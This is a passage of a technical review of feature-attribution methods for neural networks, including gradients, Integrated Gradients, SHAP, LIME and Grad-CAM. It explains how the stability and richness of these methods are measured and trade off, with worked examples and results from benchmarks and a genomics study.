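# Stability versus richness of feature attributions for explaining neural network predictions

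## What are feature attributions, and what do stability and richness mean?

A feature attribution gives each input feature of a model a score for how much it contributed to one of the model's outputs. The features can be the pixels of an image, the words of a text, the genes in a tissue sample or the columns of a table. The models discussed here are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units connected by numerical weights. A network may have millions of weights, and no one can tell by looking at them why the network labeled a particular photograph "dog". The many attribution methods differ in stability, which is roughly whether the scores stay about the same when nothing important has changed, and in richness, which is roughly whether the scores identify all the features that the model uses.

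*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts a patient has the flu. The attribution gives positive scores to "sneeze" and "headache" and a negative score to "no fatigue", which counts against the diagnosis. A doctor can compare these scores with her own medical knowledge and decide whether to trust the prediction.

How much a feature "contributed" to a prediction can be defined in more than one way. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a formula for the capital that two investments yield after ten years, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. If a contribution is the effect of investing one more dollar, the investments score 1.05 and 10. If it is the part of the final sum that came from each investment, the scores depend on the amounts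 invested. With 1,000 dollars in x₁ and 50 in x₂, they are 1,050 and 500, which reverses the order. Both definitions give correct scores, and the paper calls the first local and the second global.

A global attribution needs a baseline, an input that represents absence, such as an investment of zero or a black image. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define the attribution for a network F at an input x, relative to a baseline x′, as a vector (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x).

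### The attribution families

Gradient methods use the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. They then approximate the network near the given image by a linear function and score feature i by the size of its weight, |∂S/∂xᵢ|, where S is the network's score for the class being explained. Computing the resulting saliency map takes one backward pass through the network. The method's best-known weakness is saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though it alone determines the output.

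Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the feature's value, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ, the step that turned 10 into 500 in the investment example. Flat regions still score 0, and the scores can jump. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example of a single unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). The score of x is 0 just below x = 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it, although the output hardly changes. Any pixel whose value is 0 also scores 0 because of the multiplication. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is 0, a black ball on a white background can never show up in the map.

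Path methods add up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input. The standard one is Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient along the straight line from x′ to x, and the factor in front is the distance the feature travels. For the saturated function above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the gradient is 1 on half of the line and 0 on the other half. The average of ½ times the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, the whole change in output. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 points usually approximates the integral. A different path would give different scores, and Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line with a uniqueness argument. Lundstrom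 and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove uniqueness under other sets of axioms, so the mathematical case for Integrated Gradients as the only valid method depends on accepting one of those sets.

Propagation methods hand the output back through the network layer by layer. In layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, the output unit starts with a relevance equal to the prediction. Each unit k then distributes its relevance Rₖ over the units that feed it, in proportion to their input:

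$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here aᵢ is the activation of unit i and wᵢₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. Bach and colleagues define the method by this conservation requirement rather than by a single algorithm, so several rules qualify.

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, propagates differences from a reference input, and its contributions sum to the difference in output. At each nonlinearity, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with Δy/Δx, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. For ReLU(x − 10) with reference 0, an x just above 10 scores x − 10, the small rise in output, so the score does not jump at 10.

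The families overlap. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common variant of relevance propagation equals gradient times input in networks whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. They also found that DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients well in most cases, though not in recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. Sundararajan and colleagues object to both relevance propagation and DeepLIFT because two networks that give the same output for every input can get different scores if their internal wiring differs, and training could produce either network.

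Perturbation methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest, occlusion, sets one feature to zero and takes the drop in the class score as that feature's attribution. The attributions depend on how much of the input is removed at a time. Ancona and colleagues got different maps when they covered parts of an image with grey patches of different sizes.

Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings, average over all the possible removals:

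$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!} \left[ f_{S \cup \{i\}}(x) - f_S(x) \right]$$

N is the set of all features, and f_S(x) is the output when only the features in S are present. The weights make φᵢ the average effect of adding feature i over all orderings of the features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP methods on this formula. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect grows. The exact sum runs over 2ⁿ⁻¹ subsets per feature, which is 512 for ten features and more than 500 million for thirty, so general-purpose versions of SHAP estimate it from samples. They also need stand-in values for the absent features, typically from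 a background set of other data rows.

LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, turns off random subsets of the features, runs the model on each altered input, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to samples close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. The user sets a maximum number of features, K, so the attribution can contain at most K relevant features. Lundberg and Lee found a way to weight the samples so that this kind of regression returns Shapley values, and their Kernel SHAP uses it.

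Class-activation methods work at the last convolutional layer of an image network, where each feature map Aᵏ is a small grid that records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weights each map by its average gradient and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

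Z is the number of grid cells. For AlexNet and VGG, the grid has only 14 × 14 cells. In a picture of a cat and a dog, it separates the two animals well, but it is too coarse to show why the network chose "tiger cat" over another kind of cat. Selvaraju and colleagues recovered the cat's stripes by multiplying the grid by a fine-grained gradient map.

SmoothGrad is an add-on and not a further family. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the input n times, compute a map M for each noisy copy and take the mean:

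$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the best-looking maps, and averaging more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference. The maps were judged by eye because there was no ground truth. The same averaging can be applied to any gradient-based method, including Integrated Gradients.

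### Three sources of change

An attribution can change because the input changed, because someone trained the network again, or because the method itself draws random samples.

Input stability is how little an attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed an image by so little that the first and last versions look identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel varied widely. They suspect that such variations are mostly meaningless, but leave open the possibility that the speckle in gradient maps accurately shows a network relying on scattered pixels. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) notes that people assume an explanation carries over to inputs that look the same to them, so an unstable attribution can mislead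 them even if it is correct.

Retraining stability is how little an attribution changes when one trains the same kind of network again with a different random seed or data sample. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) names data shuffling and the random initial weights as reasons attribution maps differ between seeds. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, isolated the effect of shuffling by training ten networks to predict people's height from more than half a million genetic variants and varying only the seed that controls the order of the participants. Retraining produces a different model, and two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so their attributions can disagree even when each correctly describes its own model.

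The method's sampling can change the scores even when the model and input are fixed. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe a loan applicant, Alice, whom a credit model turns down. One SHAP run ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features. A second run on the same model and application ranks savings status, checking account status and credit history as the top three.

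To compare this variation with the effect of retraining, Hwang and colleagues used separate seeds for training and for drawing background rows, and varied one while holding the other fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on small datasets, and SHAP's sampling more on large ones. The two effects weren't perfectly separated, because Kernel SHAP also samples subsets of features, which the background seed did not control.

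Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline, and SHAP on a logistic regression involve no random draw. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) relies on this property of SHAP, because differences between its SHAP lists must then come from differences between the models, whereas LIME adds variance of its own. Ribeiro and colleagues expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it weights samples by their closeness to the input being explained. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) challenges this and identifies sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook.

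A user's settings can also change the scores, but they do so by changing what is computed, not through random variation. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) compares six ways of generating perturbed samples for a fixed model and treats the resulting shifts as sensitivity, not as evidence of which explanation is correct. Hwang and colleagues found that compressing SHAP's background data into clusters made repeated runs agree better, but the scores could differ greatly from those computed with the full background, so the better agreement came partly from computing a different quantity.

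Papers in this field use terms inconsistently. Subhash and colleagues found that what one paper calls robustness another calls stability or even fidelity. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) use "stability" to mean that the prediction stays the same when one adds a few more features to the selected ones. This differs from both input stability and retraining stability.

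### Richness is not spread

The richness of a feature attribution is how many of the features used by the model it identifies and tells apart. Recall and precision capture most of this. Recall is the share of relevant features that the attribution selects, and precision is the share of selected features that are relevant. Calculating either requires knowing which features are relevant, and we rarely know this for a real network. Reynolds and Pan got around this by mixing 400 artificial variants, whose links to height were known, with the real ones and counting how many of the artificial variants reached the top of each ranking.

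The phrase "tells apart" excludes attributions that give all features the same score. Such an attribution misses no important feature and is perfectly stable, but it carries no information about the model. So a map with many bright pixels is rich only if those pixels are the ones that matter.

People can disagree about which features a model "really uses." Take the function min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, since small changes in x₂ have no effect. Shapley values give each feature ½, since setting either one to zero would make the output zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between these answers somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule also credits only the smaller input, which Shrikumar and colleagues consider misleading because it obscures the relevance of the other input.

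### A worked example

Suppose that a model uses features 1 to 4 out of ten, and that two methods each explain it three times. To compare two runs, take the Jaccard overlap of the selected sets, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common, such as Alice's two top-three lists. The last row of the table adds a "method" that always selects everything.

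| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean overlap | Mean recall | Mean precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {1,2} | {1,2} | {1,2} | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| B | {1,2,3,4} | {1,2,3,5} | {1,2,4,6} | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Select all | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |

For method B, runs 1 and 2 share three features out of five, an overlap of 0.6, and so do runs 1 and 3. Runs 2 and 3 share only two out of six, or 0.33. The mean overlap is about 0.51. Recall is 1 in the first run and 0.75 in the other two. Method A gives the same answer every time but never reveals features 3 and 4. Method B finds more of the features the model uses, but its list changes between runs and sometimes includes a feature the model ignores. This constructed example shows that one method can be more stable while another is richer. It doesn't prove that stability and richness generally conflict, because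 a method that returned {1,2,3,4} three times would score 1 in every column.

The harm from an unstable or incomplete list of features depends on how the list is used. Ribeiro and colleagues debugged a classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy, and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". Removing the headers would not have been enough, because the classifier also used the names of prolific posters. A developer whose list omitted those names would remove the headers and stop there. If the list is unstable, she can't tell whether a word disappeared because of her repair or because she ran the method again. In a search for biomarkers, an unstable ranking leads a laboratory to study genes that the next training run would have dropped, while an incomplete one leaves real candidates unexamined.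 Subhash and colleagues argue that a scientist may prefer false alarms, which domain knowledge can weed out, to omissions, which stay hidden. They reach a different judgment for a loan applicant, who may act on a falsely listed feature without changing the decision. An incomplete list could also omit the actual reason her application failed, and an unstable one would allow a lender to rerun the explanation until it got a convenient version.

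## How are stability and richness measured?

Most stability measures compare the attribution for an input x with the attributions for inputs close to x. They differ in which inputs count as close and in how they compare two attributions. Below, φ(x) is the vector of scores that a method gives for x, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector.

### Distances between attributions

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the attribution by the change in the input and take the largest ratio within a distance ε of x:

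$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

This is the local Lipschitz estimate. A value of 5 means that, for some neighbor, the scores changed five times as much as the input did. Finding the worst neighbor takes a search, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola limited to 200 evaluations per input, or 40 for the slower LIME and SHAP, so the estimate can be too low. One search found an altered photograph of a bull mastiff that looks like the original and gets almost the same class probability (0.7307 instead of 0.7308), but has a very different gradient map. For categorical data, where inputs can't be changed slightly, they compare x only with other rows of the test data. They use the estimate only to compare methods and don't regard any particular value as ideal.

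Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a radius r:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

The two measures can give very different values near a point where an attribution jumps. The saturated function from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), has a gradient of 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it. At x = 0.99, with a radius of 0.1, the gradient changes by at most 1, so the max-sensitivity is 1. The Lipschitz ratio is about 100 because the jump is only 0.01 away, and at x = 0.999 it is about 1,000. Max-sensitivity is also easier to estimate, and Yeh and colleagues do so by sampling random neighbors.

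Both measures depend on the size of the scores. If a method divides all its scores by ten, both fall by a factor of ten, although the ranking of the features stays the same. *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) therefore uses percent changes:

$$\mathrm{RS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|_p}{\max\big(D(x, x'),\ \epsilon_{\min}\big)}$$

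The division by φ(x) goes feature by feature, and the small constant ε_min keeps the denominator above zero. Lower values mean more stable attributions. The choice of D gives three versions:

- For relative input stability, D is the percent change in the input, ‖(x − x′)/x‖.
- For relative representation stability, D is the percent change in the activations of an intermediate layer.
- For relative output stability, D is the change in the logits, which are the network's raw class scores before it converts them to probabilities.

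Percent changes can exaggerate small differences, because a rise in score from 0.001 to 0.002 counts as much as a rise from 1 to 2. They are also undefined when the starting score is 0.

Measures of input stability can also contradict one another. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, adversarial training made the structure of the gradient maps change less when noise was added to the image, but relative output stability worsened from 11.03 to 13.12. Part of the reason may be that adversarial training also makes the outputs steadier. The change in the outputs is the denominator of relative output stability, so the ratio can rise even if the attributions change less.

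### Ranks and top features

Someone who reads only the order of the features may not care how far the scores move. Spearman's rank correlation compares the orders. If feature i has rank rᵢ in one attribution and rᵢ′ in the other, and there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i (r_i - r_i')^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Top-k overlap compares only the sets of the k highest-scoring features in two attributions, S and T. Some papers report the Jaccard overlap, |S ∩ T|/|S ∪ T|, and others report |S ∩ T|/k. Two lists of 100 features that share 50 score 0.33 on the first and 0.5 on the second, so readers can't compare the numbers directly. Rank correlation and top-k overlap don't require a distance between inputs, so they also work for retraining stability.

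In images, top-k overlap treats a shift by one pixel as a complete miss. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, proposed counting a pixel in T as a match if it lies within w pixels of a pixel in S, horizontally and vertically:

$$\frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}$$

The set N_w(S) contains all pixels in the square windows around S. One experiment used random perturbations of images from ImageNet, a large photo collection, and Integrated Gradients explanations of a ResNet50 network. The ordinary overlap was 0.26, but the overlap with w = 3 was 0.71, which suggests that many of the top pixels had moved only slightly.

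However, a tolerant measure also produces more matches by chance. With w = 3, each top pixel has a 7 × 7 window. Some of their ImageNet tests use 1,000 top pixels. If those pixels were scattered, their windows could cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 pixels in a standard 224 × 224 image, so two unrelated maps could score highly. Kamath and colleagues report that 70 percent of survey answers agreed with the tolerant measure, but they counted an answer as agreement even if the person found the two maps different, as long as both seemed relatable to the image.

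### Entropy and the Gini index

Two common measures describe how widely an attribution spreads its scores. Both use each feature's share of the total, pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σⱼ|φⱼ|. Shannon entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

It is 0 if one feature has the whole score and log₂ n if all n features have equal scores. The Gini index, which economists use for income inequality, runs in the opposite direction. With the shares sorted from the smallest, p₍₁₎, to the largest, p₍ₙ₎, it is

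$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{k=1}^{n} p_{(k)} \, \frac{n - k + 0.5}{n}$$

The Gini index is 0 when all n scores are equal and 1 − 1/n when only one is nonzero. Bhusal and colleagues treat a high Gini index as desirable because it means the explanation is concise. On Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training raised the index of the gradient maps from 0.54 to 0.74. This increase could also mean that the maps now omit features the network uses.

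Take again a model that uses features 1 to 4 out of ten:

| Attribution | Entropy (bits) | Gini index | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for features 1 to 4, 0 for the rest | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal scores for features 7 to 10, 0 for the rest | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole score on feature 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Equal scores for all ten | 3.32 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

In the example, the attribution that finds every relevant feature has the same entropy and Gini index as the one that finds none. Shuffling the scores among the features never changes either measure, because neither depends on which feature has which score. A map's scores may be spread out because the network uses many pixels or because the map is noisy, and entropy and the Gini index cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires some features whose relevance is already known, such as Reynolds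 and Pan's artificial variants or decoys that have no effect.

### A constant attribution is perfectly stable

The model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ has gradient (3, 1) everywhere. A useless method could ignore the model and return (1, 3) for every input. Its Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity and relative stability measures would all be 0, and its rank correlation and top-k overlap would be 1, which are the best possible values. The correct gradient only ties with this method on input stability, and it does worse under retraining because the weights would come out slightly different each time. Entropy and the Gini index score the two attributions equally, since (1, 3) and (3, 1) contain the same numbers.

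Yeh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling the attribution with the lowest sensitivity a "vacuous constant explanation". A method can also gain stability by being partly constant. Suppose it replaces φ(x) with 0.1·φ(x) + 0.9·c, where c is any fixed list of scores. Every difference between two attributions shrinks to a tenth of its original size, and so do the Lipschitz estimate and the max-sensitivity. A ranking by stability alone can therefore put a method first because its scores hardly depend on the input.

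Yeh and colleagues pair max-sensitivity with a measure of faithfulness, which they call infidelity:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_I \Big[ \big( I^{\top}\phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - I)) \big)^2 \Big]$$

Here I is a random change to the input. The first term is the drop in output that the scores predict, and the second is the actual drop. Suppose I lowers one of the two features, chosen at random, by 1. The scores (3, 1) predict the drop exactly, so their infidelity is 0. The scores (1, 3) predict a drop of 1 when the output falls by 3, and a drop of 3 when it falls by 1, so their infidelity is 4.

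Infidelity identifies the useless method, but it doesn't rank the other methods neutrally, because the ranking depends on the choice of perturbation I. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is optimal for very small changes to single features. For other choices of I, the optimal attributions become occlusion or Shapley values when multiplied by the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, argues that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the real tension is between fidelity at the point x and fidelity averaged over the neighborhood that I defines. The section on smoothing covers a spectral score for both stability and sensitivity.

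### Which inputs should count as similar?

If a small change to an image changes a network's prediction from "dog" to "cat", the attribution should change too. Stability measures that include such cases mix the fragility of the explanation with that of the prediction. The relative measures exclude these cases by definition. *From Movements to Metrics* (2024), which tests explanations of networks that recognize human activities from skeleton data, includes the condition f(x) = f(x′) in its formulas.

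Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark around this condition. They used four methods, four networks and about 70,000 images from ImageNet and two other collections, COCO and CIFAR-10. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it, and discarded every pair in which the network's top class changed. For the remaining pairs they averaged three scores: structural similarity, which compares the maps window by window, Spearman's rank correlation, and the Jaccard overlap of the top 100 values out of 150,528. One of the methods, GradientSHAP, estimates Shapley values from gradients. The results for ImageNet were:

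| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every combination of dataset and network. The rank correlations in the table run from 0 to 1, and unrelated rankings score 0.5. The 0.603 for Integrated Gradients therefore corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.21, compared with 0.93 for Grad-CAM.

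Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that Grad-CAM's grid, which has only 7 × 7 cells here, absorbs small changes before they affect the ranking. But such a coarse map also can't separate two features within a cell, so Grad-CAM's higher stability isn't evidence that it explains predictions better. They point out that identical but incorrect attributions would score highly. The benchmark also compares pixels at the same position before and after a rotation, so a detailed map that correctly follows the rotated object loses more points than a blurry one.

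It is unclear how many pairs passed the filter. On average, 34.5 percent of the images kept their class under noise and 30.9 percent under rotation, but 1 percent or less under shifts, brightening and compression. Yet the reported average for ImageNet over all five changes is 63.3 percent. These figures can't all be right, because even the highest rates reported for the five changes average only 41 percent. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar didn't fine-tune the networks for COCO or CIFAR-10, so the ImageNet scores are the most meaningful. They found that geometric changes disturbed attributions more than changes in brightness or noise (0.497 against 0.557 on the average score). Since so few shifted or brightened images passed, this comparison is mostly between rotation and noise.

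The filter checks only the top class, so a pair passes even if the network becomes much less confident. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, impose a stricter condition. They count an input x̃ as similar to x only if the logit F_y of the predicted class is also close, and then take the average change in the attribution:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{x}}\big[\|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{x})\|_2\big], \qquad |F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \quad \|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 \le \rho$$

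Adding random noise is a poor way to find such inputs. In their example, noise of up to 0.05 per pixel led to the wrong class about half the time, and noise of up to 0.06 did so 85 percent of the time. They instead trained a separate generative network for each image, which produced similar images whose logits differed from the original's by at most 5.

Kiourti and colleagues tested the new measure on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one poorly trained network for each. An older sensitivity measure ranked the attribution methods differently for the two networks. On CIFAR-10, it ranked Integrated Gradients last for the network with 84 percent accuracy but fourth for the one with 57 percent. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks. The researchers take this as a sign that it measures the robustness of the attribution method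 and not of the network.

The consistent order could arise because the new measure uses raw distances, which favors methods that produce small scores on any network. Similar outputs also don't imply similar reasons. With f(x) = x₁ + x₂, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output, but gradient times input correctly credits a different feature in each case. The limit ρ on the distance between inputs reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method on the new measure but had the lowest fidelity, so faithfulness still has to be tested separately.

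### Separating the scores of repeated runs

Other measures deal with variation between runs of the same method, as in Alice's case. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run a method many times and estimate the distribution of each feature's score. For two features with distributions p and q, they calculate

$$d(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p(t), q(t))\, dt}{\int \max(p(t), q(t))\, dt}$$

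This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The k-stability of an attribution is the largest k for which every pair of the top k features is at least a chosen distance apart (0.9 in the experiments). If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation, a distance of 0.9 means their centers are about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

Conti and colleagues explained 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets, running each method 50 times per case. For a random forest, SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's in every case in the customer churn and diabetes datasets, 96 percent of cases in the mobile phone dataset and 74 percent in the heart disease dataset. Results were similar for three other kinds of model, but none of the four was a neural network. For churn and diabetes, SHAP's scores were almost identical from run to run, so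 the distributions of those scores could hardly overlap.

A faithful method can still have a low k, because the scores of two features that matter almost equally will overlap. k-stability then indicates that their order isn't meaningful. Important features can be easier to separate from unimportant ones than from each other. For LIME on the churn data, the top six features separated from the rest in about 60 percent of cases, but the top four did so in only about 30 percent. Guarantees about selected feature sets, covered in a later section, concern the prediction rather than the separation of scores.

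The constant attribution is a problem for this measure too. Conti and colleagues note that a method that always returns the same arbitrary scores gets perfect k-stability if the scores are distinct.

### Three chest X-ray networks

Researchers can also fix the attribution method and ask which network has the more stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that the answer depends on the method. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes and compared the attribution maps before and after fine-tuning, using the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. Their "stability" therefore concerns further training of the same network, which is neither a change of input nor a fresh training run. They used two variants of Grad-CAM: LayerCAM, which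 weights each location separately, and Grad-CAM++, which uses higher-order derivatives. The Jaccard overlap of the highlighted regions was:

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Only the top two networks swap places, and ResNet50V2 is last both times, although Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The averages in the table give more weight to rare classes, and tuberculosis, with 141 test images, gets more than half of the total weight. The paired tests in the appendix appear to count every image equally. In those tests, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks to 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting class as negligible, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ is 0.127. So the two networks are about equally stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 is more stable under Grad-CAM++.

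The choice of measure matters at least as much as the choice of method. When Elangovan and Ting also correlated the maps pixel by pixel, ResNet50V2 ranked first under both methods, with correlations of 0.403 and 0.506.

They recommend that studies of explanation stability either use at least two methods with different mathematical foundations or limit their claims to the method they tested. Limiting the claim is sensible. For example, a hospital that shows its doctors LayerCAM maps needs to know how stable those maps are, and it can't learn that from results for another method. For a claim about the network in general, testing several methods is necessary but not enough. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ both belong to the class-activation family, so the experiment doesn't show how path or Shapley methods would behave. The pixel correlations suggest that a general claim should also hold across several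 measures. A constant attribution is stable on every network, so even when methods agree about stability, a separate test is needed of whether any of them is faithful.

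## Do methods that find more features turn out less stable?

If stability and richness conflict, methods that find more of the relevant features should have scores that change more. Testing this requires measuring both qualities for the same methods, using some features known to be relevant. Reynolds and Pan did this in their height study and found no general conflict. The methods that missed the most planted features were also the least stable.

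### Four hundred planted variants

Reynolds and Pan used data from UK Biobank, a British research database with records of about 500,000 people. After quality checks, they kept about 300,000 people and more than half a million genetic variants, which are places in the genome where people differ. At each variant, a person has zero, one or two copies of the rarer version. A network with three hidden layers used these counts to predict height, adjusted for age and sex.

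To measure recall, Reynolds and Pan generated their 400 artificial variants from the participants' heights, aiming for weak correlations of 0.018 to 0.070. There were 100 of each of four types:

- Additive: each copy goes with about the same difference in height.
- Dominant: one copy goes with the same difference as two.
- Recessive: only having two copies makes a difference.
- Epistatic: the variants work in pairs, and neither member of a pair has more than a negligible correlation with height by itself.

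They trained one network on the real and artificial variants together and computed attributions for about 33,000 people whom they had kept out of the training data. Averaging the absolute scores over these people gave one ranking of the variants per method. Recall is then the share of the planted variants of type e, the set Pₑ, that reach the top k:

$$\mathrm{Recall}_k(e) = \frac{|\mathrm{Top}_k \cap P_e|}{|P_e|}$$

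The strictest cutoff was the top 1 percent, or 5,530 variants. A random ranking would have a recall of 0.01 there.

Precision is harder to measure because nobody knows which of the real variants matter for height. Reynolds and Pan trained a second network with one decoy for every real variant. They made the decoys by shuffling genotypes among people, so that each decoy is as common as the original but has no link to height. They assume that the top k contains about as many irrelevant real variants as decoys. With Dₖ decoys and Rₖ real variants in the top k, this gives

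$$\mathrm{Precision}_k = 1 - \frac{D_k}{R_k}$$

For plain gradients, the precision at the top 1 percent was 0.916. That corresponds to about 908 decoys and 10,795 real variants, about 908 of which would also be irrelevant. The true number of irrelevant variants may be higher, because people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. A network can therefore use an irrelevant variant as a stand-in for a relevant one nearby, but it can't use a decoy this way. Reynolds and Pan acknowledge that their decoys don't reproduce all the correlations in real genomes.

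For retraining stability, they trained ten more networks on the real variants alone. If variant j has a mean score of μⱼ across the ten networks and a standard deviation of σⱼ, its relative standard deviation is

$$\mathrm{RSD}_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}$$

The paper reports the median over all variants. A median of 0.4 means that the score of a typical variant varies between networks by about 40 percent of its average. In describing how the ten networks differ, one passage mentions only a different shuffling of the participants, and another also mentions different initial weights, so the variability may include both effects.

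### Smoothing improved both qualities

The table shows results at the top 1 percent for plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, with and without SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy inputs. The last column covers all variants.

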